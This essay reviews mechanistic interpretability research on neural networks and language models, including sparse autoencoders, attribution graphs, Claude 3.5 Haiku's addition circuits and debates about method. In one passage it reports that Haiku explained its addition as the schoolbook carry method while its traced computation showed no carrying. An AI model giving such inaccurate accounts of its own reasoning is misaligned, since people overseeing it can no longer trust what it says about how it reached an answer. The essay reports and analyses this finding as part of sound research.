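Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way even if they can't agree on how a single network works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test for this that doesn't require stating the interpretation. The paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

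To compare two networks, a program makes altered copies of each by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. It checks whether each network's internal activity is more like that of its own altered copies than like the other network's. The score is 0 if each network's own copies are always closer, and near 1 if they are closer only about half the time. A score near 1 means the networks probably share an interpretation.

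The method did well on networks whose solutions were known. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high against each other. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 among themselves but 0.01 against the counting networks, so the score also reflected broad similarities between solutions. A graded score is more useful than a yes or no for a case like the Clock and the Pizza, where people disagree about how similar two solutions have to be to count as the same.

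The method also separated two families of language models that earlier researchers had found to use different circuits for the same task. But it needs a list of the components that don't matter, which researchers get by first identifying a circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a network with six hidden neurons, so two researchers starting from different circuits might get different scores for the same pair of networks.

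## Large language models, whose functions are only partly described

Researchers can write down everything that a network trained to add modulo 113 has to do, but nobody can do this for a large language model. People can describe some of its functions, such as adding, translating and answering medical questions. However, they keep finding others, and they do not know how it will behave across all the text it might be given.

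### Why "it predicts text" does not describe the function

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. In the first stage of training, the model receives a penalty of −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and rises to 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. The training program adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty.

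This describes exactly how training scores a model, but not what the trained model does. A model that had memorised every sum in its training text and a model that had learned to add could receive the same penalty on that text, but only the second would get new sums right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training to evolution, a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms. Someone could know that evolution favours animals with more surviving offspring without knowing what a kidney does.

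The objective also doesn't determine what an output is for. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it, as an assistant, which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. Pickleball is a sensible guess about how the sentence continues, but a bad answer for someone who wants to know about Michael Batkin. Later training had taught the model to behave differently as an assistant, and someone who knew only that it predicts text could not tell which behaviour to expect.

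### Describing activity with features

When researchers can specify one of a model's abilities, they still have to decide which parts to use in explaining it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activations. Only a few concepts would be present at any moment, so they would rarely interfere with one another.

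A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, **h**.
2. An encoder calculates how strongly each of many features is present: **z** = σ(W₁**h** + b₁). The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the few features that remain: **ĥ** = W₂**z** + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.
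4. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α(sum of the strengths) as small as possible. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second discourages the use of many features. Some designs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.
5. A person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is active and gives it a label.

Suppose a layer's activation consists of only two numbers, and the autoencoder has features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly as either 1.2A + 1.6B or 2C. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favours C. The formula does not measure whether C functions as a unit in the language model.

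### From features to an attribution graph

A list of features does not show how they interact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to trace this for a single prompt, using what they call an attribution graph:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features learn to reproduce what the model's neurons pass on to later layers. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.
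2. For the chosen prompt, they build a replacement model in which these features stand in for the neurons. They copy from the original how much each token draws on earlier ones, and add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the link. An activation of 3 and a link of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. If another feature contributes −0.8, the total is 0.7, and the later feature becomes active if its threshold is lower than that.
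4. They delete the features and links that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group those that play a similar part.
6. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph implies.

The error nodes guarantee that the replacement model's output on the prompt matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Without such corrections, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of a set of test cases that excluded the easiest ones. In a more encouraging check, the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first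 feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original and the replacement in the same way, the differences between the two models grew from layer to layer.

Step 6 is therefore essential. Even with it, Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

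One of those successes is a simple sum. When Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph shows two main routes to the answer:

- **A rough route.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **An exact route for the last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a "lookup" feature for adding such a pair. This leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

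The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The rough estimate can be off by up to 4 without changing the result.

The network needs the lookup feature, or a similar intermediate step, to detect that two numbers sum to 5. A feature that takes the two numbers directly as input adds a separate contribution from each, and is active if the total is positive. The sums 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So if the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

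Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the activation of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for the first number's final 6 disturbed the exact route and left the rough one mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as one would expect if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, as if the digits had been 6 and 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these particular digits. The experiments are good evidence that the two routes are separate, but weaker evidence about exactly how the last digit arises.

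When asked briefly how it got 95, Haiku instead described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the sum in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step. But the two routes would work without one, and Haiku's written explanation is not by itself evidence that it carries.

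Studying the parts then revealed something about the function, because the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next entry should end in 5. In a list of references, it was active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected.

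Someone who studied Haiku's arithmetic only by giving it sums to solve would have had little reason to look at journal references. This supports the components-first view, although the researchers started with a task they could describe completely.

### Correct predictions about changes to the model

Several other graphs led to correct predictions about interventions that the researchers had not yet tried. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin or by first identifying the state, and the graph contained both a direct link and a route through features for Texas. If the route through Texas affects the answer, replacing the Texas features with California features should produce California's capital, and Haiku did answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes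 required a stronger intervention.

When Haiku wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. This was surprising because its training rewards predicting one token at a time, so it might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same sort of intervention had no effect at other positions. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss some plans.

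These experiments are stronger evidence than a graph that looks sensible, because the researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, and the outputs could have turned out differently. But the researchers predicted only what would happen after someone changed the model's activity. The experiments do not show that anyone could use the graphs to predict how an undisturbed Haiku would behave in an unfamiliar situation, which is harder and often matters more.

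### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature with a clear meaning may still be a poor guide to what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on copies of the models that could not do anything useful because their weights had been replaced with random numbers.

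Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For each one, a language model wrote an explanation of when the feature was active, and then a model had to use the explanation to recognise correctly marked examples. The features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so the test could detect a complete lack of meaning.

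A random network can pass because language already has structure. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, the network's activity will carry traces of that word, and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. They conclude that a good average score does not show that autoencoders have found anything real in trained models, but they do not rule it out.

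Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness into the autoencoder instead. In one version, training could turn each feature's direction by no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
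| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explaining when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These features were not purely random, since a limit of 37 degrees leaves some room to learn. But the small differences make it hard to argue that a high score shows an autoencoder has found the model's true units.

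Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 features that they had chosen themselves, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. These three found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. Nobody has the correct list of features for a real language model, so a researcher would see the 71% but not the missing features.

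### Different features from the same network

Autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of the model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For smaller autoencoders trained on a smaller model, the figure was 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had good explanations, so a clear label does not show that another autoencoder would learn the same feature.

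A later and larger study makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average chance of reappearing was about 75%. Removing the stable features made both the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much worse, whereas removing four times as many unstable features made little difference. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, but in only 11% of those for stable features.

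Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two people could similarly describe the same position on a field using different directions, one measuring north and east, the other north-east and south-east. In this case it would be a mistake to ask which set of directions the model really uses, and safer to make claims about the region as a whole.

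A stable feature is therefore a better candidate for a component than an unstable one. But stability shows only that different autoencoders find the same feature, and they could all be responding to the same structure in the text.

### A poor detector and parts that compensate

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in what users write. The autoencoders' features did worse than a simple baseline, and in March 2025 the researchers announced that they would give this line of work lower priority. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, presents this as part of a long series of disappointments. A simpler detector may draw on information that the autoencoder leaves out, so the result does not show that the features are unreal. But it is a fair objection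 to expecting features to be useful just because people can interpret them.

Interventions can also mislead, because the rest of the network responds to them. In 2024 work cited by Hu and colleagues, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Later parts of the network partly compensated, by an amount that varied between inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and other parts add 2 more when it is missing. Removing the head lowers the score by only 1, so an experimenter might conclude that it hardly matters.

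The finches that lost a brain region needed a day or two to recover their song. A language model's weights stay fixed during such an experiment, so its capacity to compensate must already be present. A full explanation of the network would have to include that capacity.

### Where should interpretability start?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that these difficulties come from starting in the wrong place. Part of their case is about size:

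1. The weights of an advanced model fill a file measured in terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can grasp is perhaps a paragraph long.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far simpler model could probably do the same job.
4. So a short explanation will leave out a great deal, including rare and unusual cases.
5. Unusual cases are often where the danger lies.

They conclude that researchers should study large-scale properties first, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

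The first four steps are plausible for an explanation of a whole model, but they are a weak objection to explaining one ability. A paragraph can describe Haiku's two routes to 95 without implying that Haiku is simple. The argument also applies to large-scale descriptions, since "this pattern goes with honesty" is short too and may fail in unusual cases. Representation engineering still begins inside the network, with larger components, rather than with a description of the function.

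The article's evidence about earlier methods is more troubling. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but in another collection of text the same neuron responded most to different kinds of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla used for a task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Both explanations had seemed good within a narrow range of conditions. A functional characterisation has to include that range, so these cases support describing the function more fully, though not necessarily before explaining the components.

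Chris Olah and colleagues, who began with networks that recognise images, prefer to build up from the parts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, explain that researchers using this approach treat features as the basic units, link them into circuits, and try to understand the whole from those circuits. For instance, a feature that detects curves feeds into others that detect more complicated shapes. Olah compares the work to recovering a computer program from its compiled form.

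Lindsey and colleagues, who include Olah, defend this approach by arguing that people can't test a hypothesis they haven't thought of. They add that networks may develop mechanisms nobody expects, and that guessing will become harder as models improve. They say a trained person with a graph can often see the key mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. They believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, of which the journal references are a good example, but admit that they did not write down their guesses beforehand. They also accept that methods which start from a hypothesis will remain useful, so their position is not the strictest form of the components-first view.

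Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of this research roughly nonexistent. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sees the number of success stories rising fast. Neither impression is worth much without a count of the failures, so the estimate that the method works on one prompt in four is useful. A method with that success rate has produced some returns, but it fails far too often for anyone to rely on it to inspect a model for danger. Lindsey and colleagues themselves say that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, they would take this as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

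Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have turned to a more pragmatic standard. They judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task, and prefer a simpler method if it works as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes this from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism. The pragmatic standard makes failure easy to recognise, as the harmful-intent result shows, but it tests whether a method can be relied on more than whether an explanation is true. A warning signal can be useful without a correct explanation of why it works, like the sailor's barometer, and a correct account of how Haiku adds may have no practical use.

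### Lessons from neuroscience

Martina Vilas and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics were raising objections to interpretability that cognitive neuroscience had already had to face, and proposed a framework based on that experience. Hu and colleagues think that such frameworks are too general to show what a particular result establishes. They offer five principles, together with a preliminary one about measurement:

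| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| **0. Findings depend on how one measures** | The result of swapping activity between two runs can vary with how the experimenter spoils the original input |
| **1. Treat the choice of component as a hypothesis** | In the front of the brain, information about a task remains readable from many neurons together even without the neurons that are individually selective for it |
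| **2. Separate information that is present from information the system uses** | Researchers can read the category of an object from many visual areas, but only some of them predict how people classify it |
| **3. Separate having an effect from having a particular role** | Removing an attention head changes the output, but the change also reflects how other parts respond |
| **4. Separate the roles of parts from their organisation** | Two parts may do the same job independently, or depend on each other |
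| **5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the choice of component** | Autoencoder features change between runs while the region they cover does not |

A study of mice helps explain the fourth principle, which is the least obvious. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a planning area on both sides of its brain show which movement is coming. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. The experimenters had to silence both sides to learn that one side's recovery depended on the other.

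The explanation of Haiku's addition meets these standards fairly well. The swap from 1995 to 1998 shows that the model uses the lookup feature, and the direction of the change supports a specific role for it. Suppressing each route separately gives some evidence of how the routes are organised. Ameisen and colleagues also found the same structure, though less clearly, in their 18-layer model. They connect it with other researchers' evidence that language models add by a version of the Clock, a method of rotating around a circle that some researchers had found in small networks. But some of the features they found, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, cannot be described in terms of circles, so it remains unclear which components an explanation should use.

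The principles set no fixed order, so a researcher may start anywhere and return to earlier questions, which fits the joint view. Hu and colleagues support the principles with examples from the history of both fields, which show that each mistake is possible. They have not shown that researchers who follow the principles reach correct explanations more often. It would be useful to test this on networks whose mechanisms are already known.

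### A physics of training

Another proposal is to start with the process that produces the network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a general theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They point out that nothing about training is hidden. In its simplest form, each step follows the rule

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error)

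where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Researchers can record every quantity in this equation at every moment. The obstacle, they say, is complexity and not secrecy, because billions of weights interact with one another and with data that nobody can describe simply.

Physicists predict a gas's pressure and temperature instead of the path of each molecule. Simon and colleagues want a similar theory for neural networks, which would predict broad quantities such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. Simple laws for some of these quantities already exist, as do exact solutions for some simplified networks. The researchers compare interpretability to biology and their own project to physics, and expect each to help the other. They add that it is not strange for the technology to work before anyone has the theory, since steam engines came before thermodynamics.

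The comparison makes their modest claims easy to accept. Such a theory might explain why networks tend to form certain kinds of component, which would help interpretability researchers know which parts to look for. But it would not describe what a particular model does or how it does it. Two models with the same average error might use different methods to add numbers, just as two gases at the same temperature can have different chemistry. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory should not try to describe everything.

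### Does Lewes's complaint still apply?

Lewes's objection to unobserved connections does not apply to the weights of a language model, because researchers can read all of them and do not have to assume a connection to satisfy a theory.

The links in an attribution graph, by contrast, connect features that a second network has constructed, and they describe a replacement for the model. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an older kind of transcoder produced a long chain for a prompt about Copenhagen, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept reinforcing one another. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to a few early features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model really uses the chain, it leaves out part of the mechanism. Lewes had a similar worry that preparing nerve tissue might alter or create the structures that anatomists saw, and the results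 from random networks raise the same doubt about features. But interpretability researchers are better placed than Lewes's anatomists, because they can go back to the original model and test it.

His other complaint, that physiologists credited the cell with the work of the whole, applies fully here. With a short, memorable label such as "Michael Jordan" or "planning", it is easy to overstate what a feature does. In their graph of how a model names Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. This was reasonable because the feature played a part in that prompt, but the label "Michael Jordan" would be wrong for it almost anywhere else.

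The lookup feature for 6 and 9 performs only one part of addition. It does not recognise that a table or a list of references calls for addition, choose which numbers to add, estimate the size of the answer, or decide what to do with the result. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, and other features have to use that 9 as a step towards 27. Lindsey and colleagues do not yet know how the model works out that it should add in so many different settings. Until someone does, calling the lookup feature the part of Haiku that adds would repeat the mistake Lewes described.
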